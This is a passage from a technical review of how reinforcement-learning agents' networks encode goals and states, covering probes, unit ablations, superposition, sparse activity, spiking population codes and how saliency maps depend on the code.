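| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

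The whole-layer probe in the first row failed where single channels in the same layer succeeded because the labels were different. Five channels detected blue keys with more than 90% accuracy, another five detected red keys, and three detected the gem. These channels had to detect a kind of object, whereas the probe had to identify which object the agent should collect next. All the keys are present at the start of a level, so detectors for every colour can be active at once. Working out the target from their activity also requires the rule that blue comes before green and green before red.

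The difference in labels may not be the whole explanation. A linear probe can apply that rule to clean detectors by giving the blue-key detector the most weight, then green, then red, with the gem as the default, so something else probably limited the probe's accuracy. For example, if the probe had a separate weight for every position on the map, it would have had to learn to recognize a blue key at each position from only a few examples.

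The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on the third and fourth convolutional layers, with four times as many features as channels. If the channels were mixtures of separate signals for each object, the autoencoders might have separated them. Replacing the original activity with the autoencoders' reconstruction left the agent's performance almost unchanged but, as with the channels, a single feature could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on the feature's value. The researchers take this as confirmation that the network has no separate channel for each target.

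This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the edits that redirected the agent used values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Such edits are better evidence of what the later layers can respond to than of what the features normally represent. Recording which features are active for each target during ordinary play would avoid this problem.

### Removing groups of units from a pole-balancer

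Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, silenced parts of policy networks in three control tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and balancing a pole that is already upright on a cart. The networks had two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. They set a block of neighbouring units, covering between 5% and 90% of a layer, to zero and moved the block along the layer in steps of 10.

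On average, the agents did worse as they lost more units, but the damage depended on the task and the layer. In the balancing task, removing up to half of the first layer generally made no difference, while small losses in the second layer did great harm. In the pendulum task, the second layer could lose a third of its units with little effect. Some removals even improved the score. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network may have spare capacity, or that several units carry the same information.

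These tests removed units only in blocks, and the smallest block in the first layer contained 20 units. The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so a block is effectively a random group. Damage that grows with the size of the group fits a population code, but it also fits a localised code with a few vital units, because a larger group is more likely to include one of them.

The results for the smallest blocks are consistent with this second possibility. In the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the agent failed when it lost units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 of the first layer, although many other blocks of the same size mattered little. The blocks overlapped by half, so if one vital unit lay between 100 and 119, the agent should also have failed without units 90 to 109 or without units 110 to 129. If it survived both losses, the failure probably required the loss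 of several units together. Meyes and colleagues do not discuss the neighbouring blocks.

They also correlated each unit's activity with the agent's action over an episode. In the intact agent that swings up a pole on a cart, the correlations were weak. But a UMAP plot of the first layer's activity showed it switching between two distinct states during balancing, one for each direction of the cart. They conclude that single units contribute as members of a larger group.

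But the correlations were computed over the whole episode, and the two states appeared in only part of it. Suppose a unit is active for rightward pushes while the agent balances the pole, and for leftward pushes while it swings the pole up. If the two phases are equally long and each has as many leftward pushes as rightward ones, the unit's correlation with the action is zero over the whole episode, even though its activity perfectly indicates the direction during balancing. A fair test would score every unit during balancing only and compare the best one with a probe on the whole layer.

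The pendulum task also complicates the conclusion. The damaged networks that scored highest on it had strong, varied correlations between units and actions, which Meyes and colleagues interpret as a sign that units need specific roles in that task. The direction of cause is uncertain for all three tasks, because a failing agent moves differently, and this alone can change how strongly a unit's activity correlates with the agent's actions. Meyes and colleagues say that studying a single agent on three tasks strongly limits how far their results generalize.

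### The movements of a virtual rodent

The virtual rodent's visual network was unusually sparse, but the rodent's movements come from later layers. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues studied those layers in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (2019), using agents trained on the same four tasks. The layers are a recurrent "core" followed by one to three recurrent policy layers, which control the body.

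The researchers sorted the rodent's movements into 50 clusters and found the average activity of each layer during each cluster. They then asked whether clusters with similar movements also had similar activity. If K_ij is the similarity of a layer's activity in clusters i and j, and L_ij is the similarity of the movements, both measured by dot products after subtracting the averages, the index they used, called centred kernel alignment, is

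CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The measure equals 1 when the two sets of similarities are proportional. The policy layers matched fast movements best, at 5 to 25 cycles per second, while the core matched slower movements somewhat better than fast ones. No layer, even close to the output, strongly matched the forces the rodent produced. The policy layers responded similarly to the same movement in different tasks, whereas the core's activity was largely distinct for each task.

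These comparisons show which movements a layer distinguishes, but not how many units it uses to do so, because rotating the layer's activity changes neither the index nor the participation ratio.

The study's plots of single units suggest that some quantities may be easier to read. In one task, the agent had to tap an orb twice, with 800 milliseconds between taps. Merel and colleagues averaged each unit's activity over many trials and sorted a layer's 128 units by when they were most active. The peaks were spread evenly over the time between the taps. If single trials look like the average, a unit that peaks halfway through could show by itself that half the time has passed, much like a unit for one heading in a local code.

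Ordering units by their peaks can make noise look like a sequence, because every unit has to peak somewhere. For running, however, the researchers ordered the units by their activity in one task and used that order to plot the other tasks. The sequence largely remained, which would not happen if it were only noise.

They also found that activity tended to move in circles when reduced to two dimensions. The fastest of these rotations in the policy layers followed the phase of the rodent's stride. An observer can read the phase as an angle from two weighted sums over the whole layer, just as a heading can be read from the four units in the first section. This is consistent with the sequence of peaks, because units that each peak at their own point in the stride produce a rotation when added together. The same activity can therefore look like a row of specialised units in one plot and a population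 code in another.

To test what the layers do, Merel and colleagues ranked units by how strongly their activity changed during a movement, then held groups of them at their average values. Holding 64 units of the last policy layer disrupted a spinning jump that the rodent used to reach the orb. Holding units in the core left the jump intact, but the rodent sometimes missed the orb. This supports a division of labour between the layers. It is weak evidence about the role of single units, because 64 is half the layer and, given the ranking, those units could have included any small set that the jump depended on.

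They also replaced the internal state of a layer's units with the average activity recorded during a spin. This sometimes made the rodent spin in the middle of another task, more reliably when the layer was nearer the output. Copying the whole layer's activity was therefore sometimes enough to produce the movement, but copying the activity of a few units might have been enough too.

A later study compared the virtual rodent with recordings from the brains of real rats. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) report in *Author Correction* that a software fault had excluded more than half of the usable cells in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region. The corrected count is 2,654 cells instead of 1,249, but the conclusions did not change. Findings about the structure of activity in a large population can hold after such a correction because they do not depend on any particular cell. For the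 same reason, they provide little information about what each cell does.

### Newer recurrent agents

Researchers still often read a quantity from a whole recurrent layer. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, a simulated landscape in which an agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators while seeing only its surroundings. They recorded the 512 units of the agent's recurrent layer and used ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, to predict where the agent had been and where it would go. This measures how far into the past and future the layer carries information about position. It doesn't show whether many units or only a few carry that information, because the probe can draw on all 512.

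In some of the experiments, the researchers also trained the network to output the agent's position. A small extra set of connections read the position from the same layer, so training encouraged the layer to represent position in a form that is easy to decode. Decoding worked in these agents partly because of this training, so the result may not carry over to agents trained on reward alone. The researchers also removed about 90% of the network's weights during training, which is sparsity of weights rather than of activity. The agents performed about as well as before, and in some cases their position became easier to decode.

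Single units in such agents can have recognisable responses. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) analyses recurrent agents in a branching maze mainly through the geometry of the whole population, then maps the activity of single units. Some respond to a broad region, a particular branch, a dead end or a specific sequence of moves. The paper shows selected units, so it does not establish how common such units are, or whether one of them gives the agent's location as reliably as the full layer.

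## Why does training produce one code or the other?

Training rewards an agent only for what it does, but properties of the network and the task still favour one code over another. Functions that act on each unit separately make it useful for a quantity to have its own unit. A shortage of units or chance differences in the starting weights lead to units that respond to several things. Sparse activity protects what an agent has learned about other situations, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce it, so some designers build it in. The agents in the last two sections differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which of these causes mattered.

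### Why single units can be special

Suppose one layer computes h = Wx, the next computes Vh, and nothing happens in between. Now rotate the first layer's activity with a rotation R and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights:

(V R⁻¹)(R W) x = V W x

The output is the same for every input, although the activity of the individual units has changed. If one unit encoded the goal before, several may encode it now. Training depends only on the output, so it doesn't favor either version.

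A ReLU between the layers removes this freedom. It turns h = (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if a rotation by 45 degrees first turns h into (1.41, 0), the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The networks with and without the rotation compute different things, so it matters which directions line up with single units. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and give the units of convolutional networks as an example. A language model's layers add their results to a running total that has no privileged basis, so we have no reason to expect a single unit there to have a meaning.

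In a convolutional network, this argument applies to channels but not to positions. Without the nonlinearity, a rotation could mix the channels in the same way at every square without changing the output, so only the nonlinearity makes individual channels special. Positions are special even without it, because each one receives input only from nearby squares. This helps to explain why the Sokoban agent's plan for a square was located at that square, whichever channels carried it.

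Gates in recurrent networks have a similar effect. In an LSTM, a common recurrent design, the memory c changes at each step according to

c_new = f × c_old + i × g

where g is new content, the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and the multiplication is separate for each unit. Suppose one unit remembers x and another remembers y. Closing the second unit's gate f erases y and keeps x. If the units hold (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 instead, closing one gate leaves a mixture of x and y, and closing both erases x as well. Gates therefore favour separate units for quantities that the network has to forget at different times. The Sokoban network has gated layers of this kind, which may be one reason why its channels are readable. A comparison of single channels with those of a network without gates would help to show this, but the Sokoban researchers used only probes on their network without recurrence.

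A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that quantities line up with units. The four heading units in the first section each used a ReLU and still formed a population code. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a unit in the image classifier ResNet50 that responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall walking birds. It attributes such units to the freedom to change basis, and adds that unit-wise functions only partly concentrate meaning in single units. The freedom to change basis can't fully explain the ResNet50 units, because they pass through a ReLU and a rotation would change what the network computes.

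### More features than units

Another explanation is superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed how it can arise in a toy network that compresses n features into a smaller number m of hidden units and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the hidden layer. Every feature is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

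Without the ReLU, the network represents only the m most important features. With it, the result depends on how rare the features are. Given five features and two hidden units, the network represented only two of the features, in directions at right angles, when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in directions that form a pentagon.

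In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. The interference between two features is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, then

WᵀWx = (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

The ReLU removes the negative values. Lengthening each direction vector from 1 to 1.2 raises the positive values to 1.45 and 0.45, and a bias of −0.45 then gives exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). This only works when features rarely occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the network outputs (0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0), so it misses both and indicates feature 2, which is absent.

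A simplified calculation shows how rarity changes the best arrangement. Suppose that all five features are equally important, and that each is either absent or has a value of 1. For a feature it doesn't represent, the network outputs the feature's average value. The average squared error is then:

| How often each feature is present | Two or more present | Two features at right angles | Four in opposite pairs | Five in a pentagon |
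|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% of inputs | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 26% of inputs | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 8% of inputs | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The arrangement with the lowest error changes in the same order as in the experiment. Elhage and colleagues also found that the change can be abrupt. In a version with two features and one hidden unit, a small difference in rarity or importance could determine whether the unit represented only the first feature, both features or only the second. Two agents with slightly different tasks might therefore develop different codes.

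A feature's importance, as well as its rarity, affects whether it shares a dimension with other features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best solution in a toy model tends to give the most important features a dimension each, make less important ones share, and drop the least important. Sharing was also more common in some architectures than in others.

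These results do not clearly predict which code a policy network will learn. The location of the goal affects nearly every move, and this importance favours giving it its own dimension. But in a convolutional network, the feature "cheese at this square" is true of only one square on the map, and this rarity favours sharing a dimension with other features. Even a feature with its own dimension may not have its own unit. In the toy network, no function acts on the two hidden units separately, so the pentagon can lie at any angle to them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

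### Mixing by chance

Units can also become polysemantic when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte traces this to the random initial weights. By chance, one unit may respond slightly to two features, and training then strengthens both responses. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can keep the unit responding to both. A method that makes activity sparser can therefore leave units polysemantic.

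Features can end up sharing a unit by accident. If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 100 units, about 26 units would carry two or more features and about 37 would carry none. With 1,000 units, about five would carry more than one. Real training is not this random, because a shared unit causes errors when its features often occur together and call for different actions, and separating the features reduces those errors. Accidental sharing should therefore last longest between features that rarely occur together, such as objects from different levels of a game.

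Finding a unit with two meanings isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* says that to demonstrate superposition, researchers would have to recover more features from a layer than it has units. A list of unit labels, like the one for the Sokoban channels, doesn't show how many features the layer represents.

Both explanations predict less sharing in wider networks, at least if the number of features stays the same. However, in the small agents that played Blackjack and Lunar Lander, units matched their logical formulas less well as the networks grew wider. One possible reason is that a wide network spreads a feature over several units even when it has enough units to give each feature its own. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, mentions dropout, a training method that silences random units, as one cause of such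 spreading. A feature carried by a single unit would be lost whenever that unit was silenced, so training favours copies or partial copies. This can help explain only agents trained with dropout or similar noise.

### Sparse activity and interference between states

The main argument for sparse activity concerns learning. Let φ(s) be the activity of a network's last hidden layer in state s, and let the estimated value of the state be φ(s)·w. After a visit to s, learning changes the weights w by αδφ(s), where δ is the error and α the learning rate. The estimate for another state s₂ then changes by

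αδ φ(s)·φ(s₂)

For example, if φ(s) = (1, 1, 0, 0) and φ(s₂) = (0, 1, 1, 0), the estimate for s₂ moves half as far as the estimate for s, although the agent learned nothing new about s₂. If the two states share no active units, the estimate for s₂ doesn't move. Some overlap is useful because it lets learning carry over between similar states, but overlap between unrelated states causes errors. Reinforcement learning can make these errors worse because many agents use their own estimates of later states as training targets.

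Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether enforced sparsity helps. They used a penalty called a distributional regulariser. If β is the target for a unit's average activity and m is its actual average over a batch of inputs, the penalty is

log(m/β) + β/m − 1 if m > β, and 0 otherwise

With a target of 0.1, a unit that averages 0.2 receives a penalty of 0.19, and a unit that averages 1 receives 1.40. A unit below the target receives none. If units below the target were penalized too, a unit at 0.05 would receive 0.31, more than the unit at 0.2. In several tasks, penalizing these units made activity denser than using no penalty at all.

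The four tasks were Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock its way up a hill; Puddle World, where an agent crosses a square while avoiding puddles; Acrobot, where a two-part arm must swing up; and Catcher, where a paddle catches falling objects. The researchers trained a network with a last hidden layer of 256 units to predict values from recorded behaviour. They then froze everything except the final weights, which an agent changed as it learned to act.

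The agent with the sparse network learned all four tasks about as well as an agent with tile coding, a hand-designed sparse code. With an ordinary network, the agent did poorly in all of them and learned nothing in Catcher. To measure interference, Liu and colleagues chose five states spread across Puddle World and counted how many units were active in both states of each pair:

| Network | Average number of shared active units |
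|---|---|
| With the distributional regulariser | 8.8 |
| With dropout | 31.2 |
| Ordinary | 54.0 |
| With a penalty on squared weights | 111.5 |
| With a penalty on absolute weights | 142.5 |

Both weight penalties increased the overlap, even the one that pushes weights to zero, so sparse weights did not produce sparse activity. Dropout worked well only in Puddle World, where the network's activity was fairly sparse. These comparisons support the interference explanation better than the main result does, because they suggest that the benefit did not come from regularisation in general.

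More sparsity was not always better. In Catcher, two other penalties on activity left only 2% to 3% of the units active, and those agents did badly. The type of unit also affected sparsity. Sigmoid units, whose output is always above zero, all stayed active on every input despite a similar penalty.

Each unit in the sparse network responded to only a limited region of Puddle World, which makes the unit easier to label than one active across most of the environment. But an observer would still need several units to locate the agent precisely, because the units' regions overlap.

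The experiment shows that a sparse code can help an agent learn, but not that learning produces one. The ordinary network, with the same architecture and data, did not become sparse enough. Liu and colleagues also froze the code before the agent learned to act, so interference during that stage could not have changed it. In the maze study by Wang and colleagues described earlier, sparser activity among ordinary units had no clear relation to success with new goals. The two results are compatible because interference depends on which states share active units, and a low number of active units doesn't determine that.

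### Populations built into spiking policies

Some designers build in a population code instead. They mostly work with spiking networks, which can run on chips that use little energy. The units in these networks send brief pulses, or spikes, like biological neurons. Over five time steps, a single unit can send zero to five spikes, so its firing rate has only six possible values. Ten such units with different output weights could in principle produce millions of combinations.

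Tang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Population-Coded Spiking Neural Network for Continuous Control*, gave a separate population to each number in the observation, such as the angle of a joint. Each unit responds most to a preferred value μ, and an observed value s stimulates it with a strength of

A = exp(−½ ((s − μ)/σ)²)

where σ sets how broadly the unit responds. Training adjusts both μ and σ. At the other end of the network, each number in the action also has its own population, and the action is a weighted sum of that population's firing rates. An observer can therefore read the action from these units without training a probe, because the weights of the sum are part of the network. The design does not determine the code in the layers between.

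One experiment tested populations of 2, 3, 5 and 10 units in simulated robots that hop, walk and run. Robots with larger populations earned more reward, and this held for both observation and action populations. Larger action populations covered a wider range of values, and many of their units responded to similar actions. Part of the gain could come from the extra weights that larger populations add to the network.

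With populations of ten units for each number, the spiking policies performed as well as ordinary networks. They also did better than spiking policies with one unit for each number, even when those had five times as many time steps. Spiking networks converted from ordinary ones came closer to the population-coded policies. On a running task, the best converted network scored 10,722 with 25 time steps, and the population-coded policy scored 10,729 with five. On a hopping task, with the same numbers of time steps, the converted network scored only 2,523, compared with 3,599 for the population-coded policy.

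This explains why a population code helps units that can only spike. It explains little about ordinary policy networks, whose units can take finely graded values, so one unit is precise enough to represent an angle. In *Population-Coded Spiking Neural Networks for High-Dimensional Robotic Control*, Jaisankar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the same design to a simulated robot arm that picks up an object. The spiking network reached about the same success rate as an ordinary network, but its training was slower and less regular. They did not vary population size, so their results don't show how much the population code contributed.

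### A memory that favours sparse input

Whether sparse activity helps can also depend on how the next layer uses it. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) built an agent that searches a maze for an invisible reward using a first-person view. Its visual network produces 16 features, and a high threshold keeps each one active on only about 2.5% of steps. Lin and colleagues modelled this on a part of the hippocampus (a brain region involved in navigation) where few cells are active at a time.

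Each feature feeds its own chain of 71 units. When the feature is active, it activates the first eight units in the chain, and this activity moves one unit along at every step. An active unit's place in the chain therefore shows how long ago the agent saw the feature, to within about eight steps. Training changes only the weights before and after the chains.

The researchers compared this memory with an LSTM that had a similar number of trainable weights, and with a fixed random recurrent network. They also tested all three with dense input, by removing the threshold. The success rates, averaged over several training runs, were:

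| Memory | Sparse input | Dense input |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of units | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Fixed random network | 0.51 | 0.78 |

Sparse input helped only the agent with chains, and the best agent overall used dense input and an LSTM. Lin and colleagues suggest that an LSTM can combine many weak signals over time, while the chains are better at preserving a few strong ones. When they added noise to the images, which hides weak signals, the agent with chains lost less performance than the LSTM agent. The threshold also removes information, so the two codes in the table don't carry the same content.

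Training still shaped the code within these limits. The 16 features came to respond in increasingly different places, and many units developed a preferred location, whereas units in the LSTM agent with dense input did not. To test whether the location units mattered, the researchers shuffled the outgoing weights of 32 units in a later layer. Shuffling the units that carried the least information about location did no harm. Shuffling the units that carried the most lowered the success rate by only 4.9%, but lengthened the average journey from 1,065 to 2,794 frames. Because the test shuffled 32 units at once, it doesn't show how much any one of them contributed.

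### One goal or several?

The maze agent has channels for its one visible goal, while the Heist agent uses the same channels for several targets. These cases suggest that training on one goal may produce dedicated channels and training on several may produce shared ones.

The second half has some theoretical support. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) studied ReLU networks that learned the properties of items in three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context, and others applied in only one. The networks behaved like a system in which each context-specific module was active in two of the three contexts and produced outputs for all three, while other modules cancelled the resulting errors. The tidiest solution would have been a separate module for each context.

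According to Jarvis and colleagues, this happens because reusing units across contexts reduces the error fastest. A module active in two contexts also learns from twice as many examples as a module active in one. The tendency to share grew with the number of contexts and hidden layers. If the current target in Heist acts as a context, the theory predicts channels shared across targets. But these networks were small, trained with supervision, and given the context explicitly in their input, whereas an agent in Heist has to work out its current target from the picture.

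The comparison of the two agents is much weaker evidence. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* presents its work on Heist as an extension of the maze study, but the agents differ in more than their number of goals. The Heist network is shallower, and the layer the researchers edited has a quarter as many channels as the one studied in the maze network. Having fewer channels could alone lead to sharing. The games and the training also differed.

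If an agent has only one kind of goal, we can't tell whether its channels are dedicated to that goal. When cheese is the only object to approach, a channel that marks cheese looks the same as one that marks whatever the agent should approach next. The maze agent might therefore have the same kind of general target channel as the Heist agent. Adding a second kind of object to its mazes wouldn't settle this, because the agent never learned to approach one.

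The Sokoban agent doesn't fit the conjecture neatly, because its movement channels serve all four boxes but are mostly dedicated to one direction each.

Quantities may instead share a channel unless the network has to represent them at the same place and time. This explanation fits all three agents at least as well. In Heist, the agent needs only one target at a time because the keys come in a fixed order. In Sokoban, plans for different boxes can share a channel because they usually occupy different squares, and when they overlap, the agent can use its separate short-term and long-term channels. The explanation also agrees with the toy model, in which features that rarely occur together can share with little interference, but three agents are too few to test it.

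Researchers could separate the two explanations by training identical networks on mazes that differ only in how many kinds of goal they contain and whether the agent has to track several at once. Each version would need to be trained from several random initializations, since chance can also determine which features share a unit. If the number of kinds of goal explains the difference, channels should become more shared as kinds are added, even when the agent has to track them all at once.

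## How does each code affect pictures of what an agent attends to?

Researchers use two main kinds of picture to study what an agent attends to. A channel map shows one channel's activity at every position, so it depends on the network's code. If one channel stands for keys, its map shows where the keys are, but if several channels together represent keys and locks, each map shows both. A saliency map shows how much each part of the input influences the output, and with most methods it looks the same under either code. It can therefore show that a region matters to the agent, but researchers need a localised code or a probe to find out what the agent uses the region for.

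### How saliency methods work

The simplest method asks how much an output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If F is the output, such as the score for "go left", and x is the pixel's brightness, the pixel's saliency is

S = |∂F/∂x|

This gradient describes only tiny changes. Suppose an output equals a pixel's brightness up to 1 and then stays at 1. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, although blacking out the pixel would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. With a black baseline, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

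Perturbation methods hide one patch of the image at a time and measure how far the outputs move:

S = ‖F(x) − F(x with the patch hidden)‖

Maps made by replacing one patch of the image at a time are slow to compute, because the network has to run once for every patch, and the result depends on what replaces the patch. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) studied agents that control simulated robot arms from camera images in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. Some of these agents confused a blurred patch with the target, so the map highlighted places that mattered only because of the blur. Filling the patch from an average of many camera images gave cleaner maps.

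Grad-CAM works from the channels of a convolutional layer. It first gives each channel k a weight ω_k, the average over all positions of the gradient of the action's score with respect to that channel. It then adds up the channel maps A_k with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

S = max(0, Σ ω_k A_k)

Relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. The action's score is the total relevance, and each unit j passes its relevance R_j back to the units i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions q_ij:

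R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_i′ q_i′j) × R_j

In the basic version, a contribution is a unit's activity multiplied by its weight. A common variant counts only the positive contributions. Repeating the step down to the input divides the original score among the pixels.

### Mixing a key channel and a lock channel

A small example shows which of these pictures depend on the code. Suppose an image contains one key and one lock. Channel A is 1 at the key's square and 0 elsewhere, and channel B is 1 at the lock's square and 0 elsewhere. The next layer computes the score for "go left" as 3 times the sum of A over the image plus 1 times the sum of B, which gives 4.

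Now replace the two channels with mixtures of them:

C = (A + B)/√2 and D = (A − B)/√2

The mixing has to come after the ReLU that produces A and B, since a ReLU applied to D would remove its negative values. To undo the mixing, the next layer uses a weight of (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83 for C and (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41 for D. At every square,

2.83 × C + 1.41 × D = 3 × A + 1 × B

so the network's output is the same for every image. The table compares the pictures before and after mixing. For the input gradient, it assumes that each channel's activity at its object's square rises by 1 for each unit of brightness there.

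| Picture | Before: key, lock | After: key, lock |
|---|---|---|
| First channel (A, then C) | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Second channel (B, then D) | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Gradient at the input | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Change when the object is hidden | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Relevance, all contributions | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Relevance, positive contributions only | 3, 1 | 2.4, 1.6 |

Both channel maps now show both objects. The sign of D still separates the key from the lock, as in one of the combined Sokoban channels. Signs help less when there are more objects. If four channels each contain an equal mixture of four objects, the sign in one map can at best narrow an object down to two candidates.

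Changing the code cannot change the gradient or the perturbation map if the network still computes the same function, because both depend only on how the output varies with the input. Integrated gradients also has this property, which was a requirement of its design. Dai and colleagues quote the rule that two models that compute the same function should receive identical maps.

Grad-CAM uses the hidden channels, but mixing them rotates their activities and gradients in the same way, so the sum of the products stays the same. At the key's square the sum is 2.83 × 0.71 + 1.41 × 0.71 = 3, and at the lock's square it is 2.83 × 0.71 − 1.41 × 0.71 = 1. Averaging the gradients over positions doesn't change this invariance, because the mixing is the same at every position.

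Relevance propagation gives the same map after mixing only if it counts negative contributions as well as positive ones. After mixing, C and D contribute 2 and 1 at the key's square, and 2 and −1 at the lock's, so the totals are still 3 for the key and 1 for the lock. If only positive contributions count, the key has 3 and the lock has 2. Dividing the score of 4 in these proportions gives the key 2.4 and the lock 1.6, so the lock looks more important than it did before mixing, although the agent would behave identically.

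This can happen even without negative values like D's. A network could store A + B in one channel and B in the other, with weights of 3 and −2 in the next layer. Neither channel is ever negative, so an ordinary ReLU network could use this code. The output is still 3A + B, but the positive-only rule now gives the key and the lock 2 each.

### What a channel map adds

A saliency of 3 at the key's square shows that the key affects the choice to go left. The key might matter as an item to collect, an obstacle or a landmark. A channel whose label has passed tests narrows this down by showing that the network has detected a key at that square.

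Like a successful probe, the channel map alone doesn't show that the agent uses this information. The two kinds of picture therefore work best together, and Grad-CAM provides a way to combine them. Its map is a sum with one term for each channel. Before the mixing, the term for A is 3 at the key's square and the term for B is 1 at the lock's, so each term shows an object and its influence on the action. After the mixing, the term for C is 2 at both squares, and the term for D is 1 at the key's square and −1 at the lock's. The totals are the same, but neither term shows the influence of a single object.

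A linear probe can still recover the key from a mixed code by computing (C + D)/√2 at each square, which gives A. Researchers used probes in this way to map a Sokoban agent's plan. But someone has to think of looking for keys before training such a probe, whereas an observer may notice an unexpected pattern in a channel map.

In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) present software that plays a video of a game next to the activity of every unit in the agent's network. Using it, they noticed a unit that seemed to detect submarines in the third convolutional layer of an agent trained to play the submarine game Seaquest with Ape-X, a relative of DQN. The image patches that activated the unit most strongly contained submarines. They found no such unit in agents trained by two evolutionary algorithms, where the activity seemed more spread out.

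A unit's strongest responses can mislead, as they did for the language-model unit for "prime factors", so the patches don't rule out other meanings. The comparison with the evolutionary agents is weaker still, because it is based on watching videos. A quantity that doesn't correspond to anything in the picture, such as an estimate of the remaining oxygen, is easy to miss even if it has its own unit.

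Such and colleagues also generated images that activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The image for one output unit of a Rainbow agent contained shapes like submarines and the seabed, but the images for a DQN agent's output units were not interpretable. Each of those DQN units represents the value of one action, which is a localised code, so an uninterpretable image is poor evidence of a population code.

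Researchers can also draw a saliency map for one hidden unit instead of the network's output. This map does depend on the code, since a map for C would highlight both objects. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) used relevance propagation to draw such maps for agents that played Pong. It recorded which combination of objects each important unit in the last hidden layer depended on. Common combinations were the ball alone, the ball with the agent's paddle, and the ball with the opponent's paddle.

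A unit that depends on both the ball and a paddle could represent one quantity, such as the distance between them, or carry two unrelated signals. The picture would show the same combination of objects in either case, so telling the two cases apart would require testing the unit's activity against the distance and against each object's position.

### Attention layers in Atari agents

Some researchers add a layer to the agent and draw the picture from that layer's output. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) added an attention layer after the last convolutional layer of a standard Atari network. At each position, the layer computes one positive number from the channels there and multiplies all of those channels by it. Positions with a low number pass little on to the layers that choose the action. To draw the picture, the researchers shaded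 the patch of the screen that feeds into each position in proportion to that position's number.

Mixing the channels need not change this map, because multiplying every channel at a position by the same number has the same effect before or after mixing. But two agents that behave identically can have different maps. For example, the attention layer could give every position the same number and leave later layers to select the relevant objects. The map would then be uniform even though the agent relied on particular objects. A high number at a position means that information from it passes through the attention layer, but later layers may not use that information.

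The researchers trained five agents of each design on each of six games. One design kept the standard convolutional layers, which gave coarse maps. Another used layers whose positions each cover a small patch of the screen, which gave sharp ones. They named the designs "Sparse" and "Dense", but these names describe the convolutional layers rather than how many units are active. The average scores were:

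| Game | No attention layer | Coarse maps | Sharp maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

The coarse maps lowered scores little or not at all. The apparent gain in Space Invaders is unreliable because the standard deviation, 13,230, was larger than the average score. The sharp maps came with lower scores in five of the six games, but sharper attention may not be the cause. To fit the network into memory, that design sums each channel over all positions, which discards information about where things are. Adding the same summing step to the coarse design lowered its scores in every game.

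They also compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked. One measure rescales a map to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked, so the score expected by chance is about 0. No design was best overall. Nikulin and colleagues report that all the models did better than random, but on this measure the sharp maps averaged below chance, at −0.14 in Ms. Pac-Man and −0.23 in Space Invaders. A good match would show only that the agent's map resembles human gaze, and an agent may play well by attending to something people ignore.

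### Making attention maps sparser

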